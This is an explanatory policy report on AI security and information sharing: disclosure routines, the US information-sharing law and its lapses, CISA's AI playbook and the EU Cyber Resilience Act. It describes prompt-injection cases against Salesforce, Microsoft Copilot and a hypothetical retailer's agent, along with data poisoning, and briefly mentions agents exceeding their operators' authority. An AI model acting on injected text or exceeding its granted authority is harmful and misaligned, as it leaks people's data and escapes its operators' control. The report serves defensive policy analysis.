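# How governments can involve vendors, business users and security researchers in AI security

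## Who builds, sells and uses AI products, and where security fails

AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and keeping those systems from damaging others. Public discussion centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But businesses often get AI models inside products that other firms have assembled and sold. Any of these firms can introduce a weakness, and the firm that notices it often can't fix it. Governments that want secure AI products therefore have to decide how to involve vendors, business users and independent security researchers, and how far to rely on invitation, law or industry's own arrangements.

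### The roles in the chain

A vendor sells a product or service that contains AI, whether or not it trained the model inside. An integrator connects models, data and software tools into a working system for a customer. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the system in its own operations. Open-source maintainers and outside researchers also matter for security, though they may have no contract with any of these organizations. Maintainers look after freely available code that vendors and integrators build into their products, and outside researchers test systems for flaws without working for the maker.

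One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, so it can be upstream of one firm and downstream of another. Governments also define the roles differently. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of requirements, treats anyone who creates or adapts a model or system as a "developer". It classes both a client and the contractor who embeds AI for that client as "system operators". A firm that sells models or components without helping to develop or deploy them probably falls outside the Code, even though it may be the only firm in the chain that the customer knows by name.

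### Attacks on AI systems, and harm done through them

The UK government's 2024 *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* separated cyber security risks *to* AI from those that stem *from* AI. It covered only risks to AI and left the rest to other parts of government.

Attacks on AI systems take several forms. In prompt injection, an AI system reads text written by an attacker and treats it as an instruction. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a model's training data so that the model performs worse or responds in a chosen way to a particular trigger. A malicious model file contains hidden code that runs when someone loads the model. An attacker who steals the credentials for a connected tool, such as the login an AI system uses to read customer records, can use that tool without deceiving the model.

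The evidence that these things happen is uneven. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries revised *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance hosted by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The agencies state that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but name no victim. They also cite 2025 research in which malicious model files kept reaching popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks.

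Prompt injection in business products is better documented. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two flaws, which the companies have patched. In Salesforce's Agentforce, an attacker could write instructions into a public enquiry form, and the AI system would return sales records by email. In Microsoft's Copilot, text in a form could trigger connected actions that sent customer data to an outside address. The report gives no sign that anyone exploited these flaws. AI products can also leak credentials. NVD's *CVE-2026-25650 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that versions before 0.1.10 of a connector between AI tools and Salesforce could disclose the token that gives access to a Salesforce account.

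Harm can also come through AI systems. Attackers can use a model to search other people's software for vulnerabilities faster than they could by hand. An agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text) can also exceed the authority its operator gave it, as agents did in several break-ins in 2026.

The distinction matters for policy because the two kinds of incident have different victims. When someone attacks an AI system, the first victim is usually its deployer or the deployer's customers, who are connected by contract to someone who can fix it. When an agent breaks into a stranger's network, the victim may have no relationship with any firm in the chain and may not know whom to contact. A single incident can be of both kinds, as when an attacker injects a prompt into one company's agent and the agent then does damage at another company.

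### A retailer's customer-service agent

A hypothetical case shows how knowledge is divided. A mid-sized retailer buys an agent from a vendor and deploys it to answer customers' questions, look up orders and start refunds. An integrator built the agent on a model that a frontier developer hosts, using an open-source library to pass messages between the model and other software. The integrator then connected the agent to two outside tools, an email service and the customer database that the retailer rents from another software company.

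| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it could lose by reporting a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Requests to its model and the model's answers, but little of what follows in the retailer's systems | The model, its filters, and who may use it | Confidence in the model among all its customers |
| Vendor | Its own product, and complaints from every business that bought it | Product settings, standing instructions to the model, updates | Sales, and money if buyers claim under their contracts |
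| Integrator | The connections and permissions it set up, often only until it hands the system over | Which tools and data the agent can reach | The client, since the fault may be its own design |
| Open-source maintainer | The library's code, but seldom who uses it | The next version of the library, which nobody has to install | Unpaid time, and the safety of users who have not updated when attackers read the notice |
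| Provider of an outside tool | Requests that arrive under the retailer's login | Its own access rules, and whether that login still works | Customers who conclude that the tool itself is unsafe |
| Retailer | Conversations, complaints and its own records, but not the model or the library | Whether the agent runs, and what it may do | Customers' trust, and possibly a regulator's patience |
| Outside researcher | What any customer sees, plus public code | Nothing | An account, or the cost of a lawyer if the company objects |

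Suppose an attacker writes an instruction into the comment box of a returns form. While processing the return, the agent reads the comment, treats it as an instruction from its operator, looks up other customers' addresses and emails them to the attacker. The frontier developer sees a request like thousands of others, and the email provider sees an ordinary message from a paying customer. The retailer learns of the leak when somebody complains, and cannot tell whether the model, the library or the integrator's choice of permissions was at fault. Several parties could have prevented the leak. The integrator had the simplest way to do so, which was to block the agent from emailing new recipients.

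The case is realistic. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that security researchers had got full customer records out of a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a kit for making such agents. Microsoft patched the problem.

### What frontier developers cannot see or repair

There is still a reasonable argument for concentrating on the frontier developers. They are few, they have large security teams, and an improvement to one model protects every product built on it. If a model could reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's text, the attack on the retailer would fail whatever the integrator had done.

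That approach alone may not stop prompt injection. The Record's *AI systems 'subject to new types of vulnerabilities'* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre pointed to research suggesting that a language model cannot inherently distinguish an instruction from the data it needs for a task. That judgement concerned much weaker models than those of 2026 and would be limited evidence on its own, but Microsoft and Salesforce were still patching products against the same kind of attack in 2026. The leaking connector is a clearer case because its flaw was in ordinary code outside any model, so improving a model would not have fixed it.

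Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party generally sees and controls only the components it manages, so tests of the model alone miss what happens when components interact. They give the example of a hypothetical workplace chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The system then files a formal report. Each component does roughly what its maker intended, but the outcome is still wrong. They argue that publishing the model's internals would not solve this, because the software around an open model can remain closed to everyone but its owner.

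*AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a narrower version of the problem, in which a firm must explain its system's output but cannot probe a supplier's model as it could its own. The firm has to base its explanation on the ones it receives, and errors can accumulate along the way. The retailer would face this problem if a regulator asked why the agent sent the email.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why suppliers may not warn a business about a risk it bears. They may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the combination of parts and stay hidden until the customer switches the system on. Legal protection for sharing, or a legal duty to report, can get suppliers to disclose what they already know, but finding a risk that no supplier has noticed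 requires testing the assembled system. The retailer, its integrator or an outside researcher is better placed to do that than the firm that trained the model.

Some deployers can use their purchasing power to get better security terms from suppliers. The eight-country guidance advises buyers to make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents on discovery, and to write security requirements into contracts. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that large business customers can have real influence over model and infrastructure providers, while users in general see little of what happens upstream. A mid-sized retailer can ask for the same terms as a bank, but it probably won't get them.

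These ideas predate the widespread public use of chatbots. In July 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with Stanford's cyber policy centre. Most participants endorsed a recommendation that organisations deploying AI should set up arrangements for sharing information about threats.

### How a vulnerability moves from discovery to publication

Software security already has a routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for cases where one party finds a flaw and another must repair it. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and the parties publish it after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. A vulnerability here is a weakness that an attacker can use to defeat a system's security. AI flaws are a broader category that includes any weakness in an AI system that can lead to harm, even one that software engineers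 wouldn't call a security bug.

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, set out how suppliers should handle vulnerability reports from security researchers. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises suppliers to begin by publishing a policy on what researchers may test and where to send reports.

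A researcher who finds that a retailer's AI agent reveals other people's orders can report this to the agent's supplier or to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes on reports and helps the parties work together. CISA suggests that the supplier reply within two or three business days. It also recommends keeping such reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* notes that many organisations still lack any clear way for researchers to contact them.

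The supplier then checks that the reported problem is real, judges how much damage it could do and ranks it against its other work. If the problem needs a fix, the supplier writes a patch or finds a workaround, such as a change of settings. CISA encourages suppliers to show the fix to the researcher, who can confirm that it works, and to search the product for other flaws of the same kind.

The parties keep the flaw secret until publication, which is called an embargo. This gives the vendor time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, but attackers may find it independently, and each additional participant could leak it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers AI along with medical devices, industrial equipment and other technology. To prevent a vendor from blocking publication indefinitely by not responding, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first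 trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists.

Flaws are normally published in an advisory that lists the affected versions, describes the danger and the steps customers should take, and credits the researcher. CISA discourages "silent fixes", in which a supplier repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are far less likely to install an update when they don't know what it is for.

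In 2025, Salesforce fixed a flaw in Agentforce six weeks after it was reported, in a case that went fairly smoothly. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the security firm Noma reported the flaw on 28 July and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. Salesforce put a fix in place on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September. Salesforce does not tell people who report flaws in advance how long a fix will take.

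That case had one finder and one vendor. A flaw in the retailer's agent would be harder to report, because the researcher sees only the retailer's website and cannot know whether to contact the retailer, the vendor, the integrator or the maintainer of an unnamed library. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treats products assembled from several organisations' components as a separate problem, because coordination grows rapidly more complex with each party. In its scheme, deployers sometimes join the coordination, but their main work comes at the end, when they receive the advisory and apply the fix. That may be too late for an agent whose faults often depend on how a particular business has connected it.

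Researchers also have to consider how an organisation might react to their report. CISA acknowledges that companies, open-source projects and government agencies sometimes respond to unsolicited reports with fear instead of engaging with them, which drives away people who were trying to help. Its July guidance therefore includes sample wording for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith research within stated limits will not lead to legal action.

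Two institutions spread the resulting knowledge. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each disclosed software vulnerability its own identifier. The Copilot flaw became CVE-2026-21520. The retailer's security staff, the vendor's engineers and an automatic scanner can all use that number to refer to the same flaw and look up whether a fix exists. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and CISA considers a product's own supplier the best placed to do so. The rules work well for ordinary software but less well for AI flaws.

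An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets firms in one sector exchange warnings about threats. They can share information that doesn't belong in a catalogue of flaws, such as news that someone is trying the same trick on one shop after another. ISACs also relay official advice. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) brought CISA's guidance to water utilities the day after its release.

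### Four views of what governments should do

Supporters of protected voluntary sharing think firms will pass on what they know about attacks and flaws if the law shields them from the consequences. Supporters of legal duties think that suppliers and deployers have too much to lose by speaking up, and that the law must require them to secure their products and report what goes wrong. Many security researchers think governments should give priority to protecting people who find flaws through good-faith testing from lawsuits, prosecution and account closures. Supporters of industry-run coordination would leave it to the companies that understand the systems to exchange warnings and handle reports, with government taking part but not in charge.

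## The case for voluntary sharing under legal protection

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's agent notices that somebody is planting instructions in the comment boxes of returns forms. The vendor has the text of the instructions, the address that received the stolen records, and a filter that blocks the attack. Every business with a similar agent could use all three the same day. A government agency could pass them on, but it can't see the vendor's logs and doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

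The vendor's lawyer then explains the risks of reporting the attack. A journalist could obtain the report under freedom of information law, and a regulator could use it to open a case. Competitors who share product information might attract an antitrust complaint. If the report includes the lawyer's analysis, the vendor could lose the right to keep that analysis out of court. The warning would mostly help other businesses but put only the vendor at risk, so the vendor waits until it has finished its investigation, and by then the attacker has changed the wording of the attack.

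Supporters of protected voluntary sharing want the law to remove those risks so that the vendor can send its warning on Monday. They think a legal duty to report would work less well, because a firm that must report has reason to wait until it is certain and then write as little as the rule allows, while defenders need rough, early information that may turn out to be wrong.

### What the 2015 law protects

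The United States already has such a law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015. It is known as CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency with the same initials. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) traces the law to a series of attacks on American companies. The security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had been stealing companies' intellectual property for years, and the 2014 break-in at Sony Pictures showed that states would attack private firms for political ends.

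CISA 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out the main protections. Companies are exempt from antitrust liability for exchanging this information with one another. The public cannot obtain it through federal, state or local freedom of information laws, and a company that shares it keeps its legal privilege and trade secret protection. Regulators may not use it in enforcement. The law also overrides conflicting state law. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies that fear expensive litigation, describes this override as critical to them.

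According to CNAS, companies are protected from lawsuits arising from the act of sharing only if they send the information through channels that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has designated. An engineer who informally tells a contact at another agency gets less protection. Before sharing, a company must also remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat.

Some critics doubt that legal risk keeps firms from sharing information. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the antitrust worry largely unfounded, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have maintained for over two decades that legitimate sharing of technical threat information does not break antitrust law. It blames government clearinghouses that deliver information too late, and threat feeds with so little context that businesses often ignore them.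 The antitrust point is a good one, although a policy statement by two agencies does not stop a private competitor from suing. The point also does not address disclosure to journalists, use by regulators or loss of privilege, which would probably worry the retailer's vendor more.

### What CISA asks firms to send

In January 2025 CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* to apply this approach to AI. It came out of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) is written for AI providers, developers and adopters, so both the retailer and its vendor may send a report. Companies outside the partnership can write to the same email address. Sharing is voluntary, but CISA asks companies to share "early and often" because the root cause of a security problem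 in an AI system is hard to find.

The Playbook covers only security. CISA leaves out risks to life, health, property and the environment, along with fairness and ethics, and tells firms to handle those through their own procedures. The Playbook applies if an attacker tricks a pharmacy's AI agent into revealing prescriptions, but not if the agent recommends a dangerous dose with no attacker involved.

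CISA's checklist has nine headings, and CISA accepts reports that fill in only some of them. Many of the items would apply to any cyber incident, such as how the firm noticed the problem, which internet addresses were involved, who the victims were and how confident the firm is. For AI incidents, CISA also asks for the model's name, version and source, what is known about its training data, any agents or outside platforms in use, and the external systems the model may have had access to. It also asks for the attacker's prompt and the response that shows the attack worked. In the retailer's case, these would be the comment from the returns form and the email the agent sent. Another vendor could use that text to test its own product in a few minutes, which would not be possible if the report only mentioned "a prompt injection".

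Senders label information under the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely recipients may share it. RED restricts it to the people in the exchange. AMBER lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, and a stricter version excludes clients. GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community, and CLEAR sets no limit. The labels have no legal force of their own, so senders rely on recipients to follow them.

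CISA first sorts each report and checks that it is sound. The agency then combines it with other data, removes identifying details and decides what to do. It may notify victims, distribute a way of detecting the attack, publish a warning or work with others to disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. If the label allows it, CISA may also pass the information to companies, state and local governments and foreign partners. The fact sheet sets no deadline for any of these steps, so a vendor that submits a report has no assurance that other vendors will hear about it within days.

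The Playbook works through the case of Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police forces. Clearview kept its source code in a password-protected repository, but in 2020 a security researcher found that a wrong setting allowed anybody to register an account and go in. The repository held working credentials, copies of the company's apps and the keys to cloud storage with about 70,000 videos. An intruder with access to training data could have corrupted the face-matching model as well as stealing from it. Under the checklist Clearview would report the faulty setting, the exposed credentials, the systems they opened, whether anyone besides the researcher had got in, and what it had done about it. (The other worked case concerns a malicious package that attackers slipped into the supply of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library.)

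Clearview's case is an easy one for a sharing scheme because the fault was an ordinary configuration error, of a kind that security teams have described to one another for decades, and the company could fix it in one place. But an outsider found the fault, and a scheme that protects companies when they share does not help a company that has not yet noticed its problem.

### Whether a prompt injection or a poisoned model qualifies

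According to CISA's fact sheet, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects AI-related information only to the extent that it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. Congress wrote those definitions years before businesses used AI agents that attackers could target.

The statute's definitions are broad. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The threat must involve an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. Actions that only breach a consumer's terms of service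 are excluded.

On a plain reading, the reports that an AI vendor might want to send would come out roughly as follows.

| What the firm wants to report | Does it qualify? | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|
| The comment that made the retailer's agent email customers' addresses | Very probably | Whether there was any control to defeat, if the integrator had let the agent email anyone |
| A filter that catches such comments | Yes, as a defensive measure | Hardly any |
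| A downloaded model file with hidden code that runs on loading | Yes | None; this is ordinary malicious software |
| A model that misbehaves because an attacker altered its training data | Probably | Whether the attacker did anything unauthorised, if he only posted text on a public website that the developer later collected |
| A wording that gets a consumer chatbot to ignore its maker's rules | Uncertain | The exclusion for breaches of consumer terms |
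| An agent that deletes its own operator's records by mistake | Probably not | No attacker, and perhaps no unauthorised effort |

The doubt about the prompt injection is smaller than it looks. Even if the integrator had set no limit on whom the agent could email, the attacker still obtained other people's addresses without permission, and the statute expressly includes a description of the information that an incident exposed. The poisoned model is a harder case, as much because of the evidence as the law. A deployer may see only that the model gives strange answers to certain inputs, and be unable to tell whether the cause is tampering or poor data. The statute does cover anomalous activity that *appears* to indicate a vulnerability, but a cautious lawyer might still want to know more before approving the report, which would use up the time the law was meant to save.

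CISA's checklist also goes beyond the definitions. It covers whether the harm was financial or reputational, and whether the firm has responded by fixing the problem, transferring the risk or accepting it. "Risk acceptance" means the firm knows about the weakness and has decided to live with it. That is useful for CISA to know, but it isn't obviously needed to describe a threat, and it is not a defensive measure. A firm that fills in the whole form may be sharing both protected and unprotected facts.

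A bill in Congress would add a definition of AI to the law, which would remove any argument that an AI model is not an information system. The definition would not by itself decide whether getting a chatbot to break one of its rules counts as defeating a security control.

### A law with short expiry dates

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before the federal government shut down, and a funding bill restored it six weeks later, on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that runs to 30 September 2026. According to Wiley Rein, this extension is retroactive to the original expiry date. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that Congress did not change the law's definitions or conditions.

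Another stopgap funding bill then extended the law to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* reports that the Senate approved the bill on 8 August by 90 votes to 6. The House approved it in September.

Supporters hope to secure a longer extension through the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House-passed version would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The section would also define AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time and to offer voluntary technical help to the organisations that use them. That help could matter to a mid-sized retailer, which may have no staff who know what to do with an indicator. Thirty-five business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and groups for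 banks, hospitals and water utilities, asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section in the final bill.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is one of two obstacles that have held up a long renewal in the Senate. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) calls him a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts, because he wants the renewal to deal with free speech. Paul has long accused CISA, the agency, of helping to suppress lawful speech in its past work on disinformation. That complaint is mostly unrelated to the exchange of malicious addresses and attack methods, but a must-pass renewal gives him leverage over the agency that he would not otherwise have.

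The defence bill offers a way around Paul's committee, but it has stalled for unrelated reasons. A vote on 14 July to begin debating the Senate's version failed, 50 to 46. Democrats opposed it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall funding level. By the beginning of November the Senate had still not taken up the bill. Paul's control of the committee is also ending. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes the Democrat Maggie Hassan as its incoming chair in the new Congress. If the renewal is not included in the defence bill, Congress would need another short extension to cover the gap before she can act.

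The first lapse unintentionally tested how much the law matters. During it, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warned in American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* that companies in other industries would probably share less, leaving blind spots. She was especially concerned about technology suppliers such as Microsoft and Google, whose warnings banks depend on. Afterwards, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the effect on actual sharing appeared to have been limited.

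This is weak evidence against the strongest claims for the law. Six weeks is too short for most companies to rewrite their procedures, and many probably expected Congress to restore the protection. A company that believed the law was gone for good might behave differently. Repeated short extensions do damage more slowly, because a vendor deciding whether to build an automatic feed to the government can't be sure the legal protection will still exist when the feed is finished.

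### The AI-ISAC and ANCHOR-CI

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up and lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), working with the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and the White House cyber office. Most existing ISACs serve only one sector. A retailer, a bank and a hospital may all run agents from the same vendor, and an AI-ISAC could share a warning with all three sectors.

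A plan of this kind sets out what the administration wants, but it does not provide members, staff or legal protection. A new centre would depend on CISA 2015 like the others. When industry associations pressed House leaders in July 2026 to renew the law, the new body they cited was Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities. They said the administration itself had made clear that Gold Eagle relies on the law's protections.

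Companies also need to talk to government about matters other than threat indicators, such as which weaknesses to fix first or how an industry would cope if a widely used model had to be switched off. For almost two decades, they did much of this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which DHS closed in March 2025. ANCHOR-CI, the advisory framework that replaced it, omits the council's liability protection. A company that shares a malicious address at an ANCHOR-CI meeting can still rely on CISA 2015 for protection, but that law probably doesn't cover a company explaining why it has delayed a fix. An agency might learn from such an explanation that a whole industry has the same problem.

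### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

The best evidence on whether protection leads to sharing comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA launched in 2016 to carry out the 2015 law. Participants' computers send indicators to CISA, which automatically sends them to the other participants in a standard format. Companies that use AIS get the law's protections, so the service should have grown if legal fear were the main obstacle to sharing.

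Participation grew at first. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2022) found that the number of federal participants reportedly rose by more than 15 per cent over 2019 and 2020, and the number of non-federal participants by 13 per cent. It also found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

The number of the service's participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest level since 2017, according to the auditors' 2024 audit, summarised in teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report*. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent over the same two years. The law was in force throughout, with its protections unchanged.

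The auditors blamed poor outreach, since CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. According to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA attributed part of the drop to a federal partner that had stopped sharing. The figures are consistent with that explanation, because participants fell by a little over half and indicators by far more, as one would expect if a few large sources had supplied most of the material. A change of system may also have contributed. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation that disputes part of the audit, notes that CISA moved to a new version of AIS in March 2022.

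CISA told the auditors that it had spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, The Record reported, so money was apparently not the main difficulty. But CISA had no detailed account of where the money went, which makes it impossible to work out what AIS cost or whether another channel would have done more with the same funds.

CISA has since improved its record-keeping and guidance. But in September 2025, days before the law first expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) concluded that the agency had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for the continued use of AIS.

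CISA 2015 also protects information that companies share with each other directly or through ISACs. The AIS figures don't include this sharing, so their decline doesn't mean that companies stopped talking. Wiley Rein credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. The companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and shared what they had learned with 80 other countries, and the FBI praised the collaboration. But companies have their own reasons to cooperate when a crisis threatens their whole industry, and nobody can say how much less they would have shared without the law.

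The AIS figures do suggest that legal protection alone will not get firms to share. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has identified several other barriers, which MeriTalk lists as reluctance to share, the classification of data, the lack of any policy requiring agencies to share, inconsistent formats and a shortage of resources. Liability protection addresses part of the reluctance. For the other barriers, GAO described practical remedies, such as easier declassification and agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help agencies that had trouble connecting to CISA's sharing tool.

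Some industries have no dedicated channel for reporting cyber incidents. A food company whose ordering agent leaked data could have complete legal protection and still not know whom to tell. MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* describes a November 2026 review in which GAO found that neither of the two departments responsible for the food sector was giving CISA continuous, real-time information on threats. The Food and Drug Administration had no formal process for collecting cyber data from the sector, and companies had no dedicated way to report a cyber incident to it. The agriculture department had nobody assigned full time to the work.

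GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) looks at AI more directly. GAO reviewed the literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. Multiple experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. GAO offers policymakers 16 options, including improving the sharing of threat information, harmonising cybersecurity requirements and applying basic security practices better.

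The report makes a stronger case that more sharing is needed than that legal protection would produce it. GAO mainly asked about defenders who use AI tools to protect their networks, which is a different problem from getting AI vendors to report flaws in their products. The report also lists options without recommending any of them. Experts want more sharing, but that is weak evidence that a liability shield would produce it, since the United States had one for almost all of the previous eleven years.

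### When speaking up costs more

A vendor loses nothing by sharing information about somebody else, such as an attacker's email address, and may look competent. It has much more to lose by reporting that its own agent has leaked records at forty customers, because those customers may cancel or demand compensation and competitors will hear of it. CISA 2015 does little about these losses. It protects firms from lawsuits over sharing information but not over the leak itself, so a person whose address the agent gave away can still sue. Critics of the voluntary approach conclude that firms will keep their promises to share except when the information is most important.

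Events in spring 2026 give them some support. The White House cyber office wrote to large technology companies with questions about AI, cybersecurity and information sharing, and TechTarget's *News brief* reports that some were hesitant to hand over sensitive information. They may have had good reason. CISA 2015 was in force at the time, but answers to general questions about how a firm uses AI would often fall outside its definition of an indicator, and so outside its protection.

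Defenders of voluntary sharing can reply that most of what other businesses need is information that vendors have little reason to withhold. To block the attack on returns forms, a second retailer needs the attacker's wording and the filter, but doesn't need to know how many of the vendor's customers were harmed or who was at fault. A scheme that reliably delivered the wording on the first day would prevent a good deal of harm, even if vendors never disclosed the number of customers harmed or admitted fault.

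Supporters of voluntary sharing can add that firms would still be reluctant to disclose incidents under a legal duty to report. A firm with much to lose can read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, or leave the investigation to lawyers so that little is written down. If knowing about a flaw brings a penalty, some firms will test less. On this view, firms that disclose need stronger legal protection. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill of November 2026, would provide some. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings.

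The reply is convincing for information about attackers and much less so for a company's own mistakes. In the retailer's case, the most useful fact is that the integrator allowed the agent to email people it had never written to. The integrator may have set up the same permission for a dozen other clients. CISA 2015 would probably protect a report of that weakness, and the ROOT CAUSE board might uncover it after a major disaster. Neither gives the integrator a reason to report the weakness now, when it could quietly change the setting for each client without losing any of them.

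## The case for legal duties on suppliers and deployers

Supporters of legal duties would start by requiring that integrator to fix its product and warn its customers, even if the warning loses it business.

### Why buyers may not get the security they would pay for

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two AI customer-service agents. It can compare their prices and try out their answers, but it can't tell which would resist an instruction hidden in a returns form, and both vendors promise that theirs would. A vendor that has paid for months of testing must charge more for a benefit the buyer can't see, so it loses the sale. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one offer an average price, and the owners of sound cars stop selling.

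The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is based on a similar diagnosis. Its opening recital cites widespread vulnerabilities, inconsistent security updates, and users who lack the information to choose secure products or use them safely.

Insecure products also cost their makers less than they cost everybody else. In an invented example, better testing would cost a vendor €300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious leak from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A leak would do €4 million of total damage, of which the vendor would bear €400,000 in refunds and lost contracts. On average, the testing would prevent €600,000 of damage a year, twice what it costs. But it would save the vendor only €60,000 a year, so a vendor that follows its own interest won't pay for it.

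Large customers can correct some of this through their contracts, but the people whose addresses leak have no contract with the vendor. The vendor should therefore bear more of the cost, but it doesn't follow that detailed duties are the best way to achieve this. Making vendors pay compensation would also shift the cost, and the EU adopted a new directive on liability for defective products on the same day as the Cyber Resilience Act.

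Supporters add that voluntary schemes attract firms that already take security seriously. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* cites a survey by Make UK, which represents manufacturers. The survey found that 30 per cent of UK manufacturers had suffered a cyber incident in their own business or supply chain in the previous year, and only half of those had a plan for responding to one. A firm without a plan is unlikely to be exchanging threat data with a government agency. The survey was about cyber incidents in general, not AI products in particular, but firms are probably no better prepared for an unfamiliar technology than for familiar ones.

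### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It covers AI products on the same terms as other software. It also applies to makers outside the EU (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), so an American or British vendor must comply if it sells to customers in France.

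Hosted services are the difficult part because businesses use so many AI products over the internet. The Act covers processing on a remote server only if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the remote software or took responsibility for its design. Penningtons Manches Cooper conclude that standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between software that runs on the user's own system and software that the user only accesses online.

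Applied to AI products, those tests give roughly these results.

| AI product | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant that programmers install and that relies on its maker's servers | Yes, including the servers | The maker designed both, and the program needs the servers |
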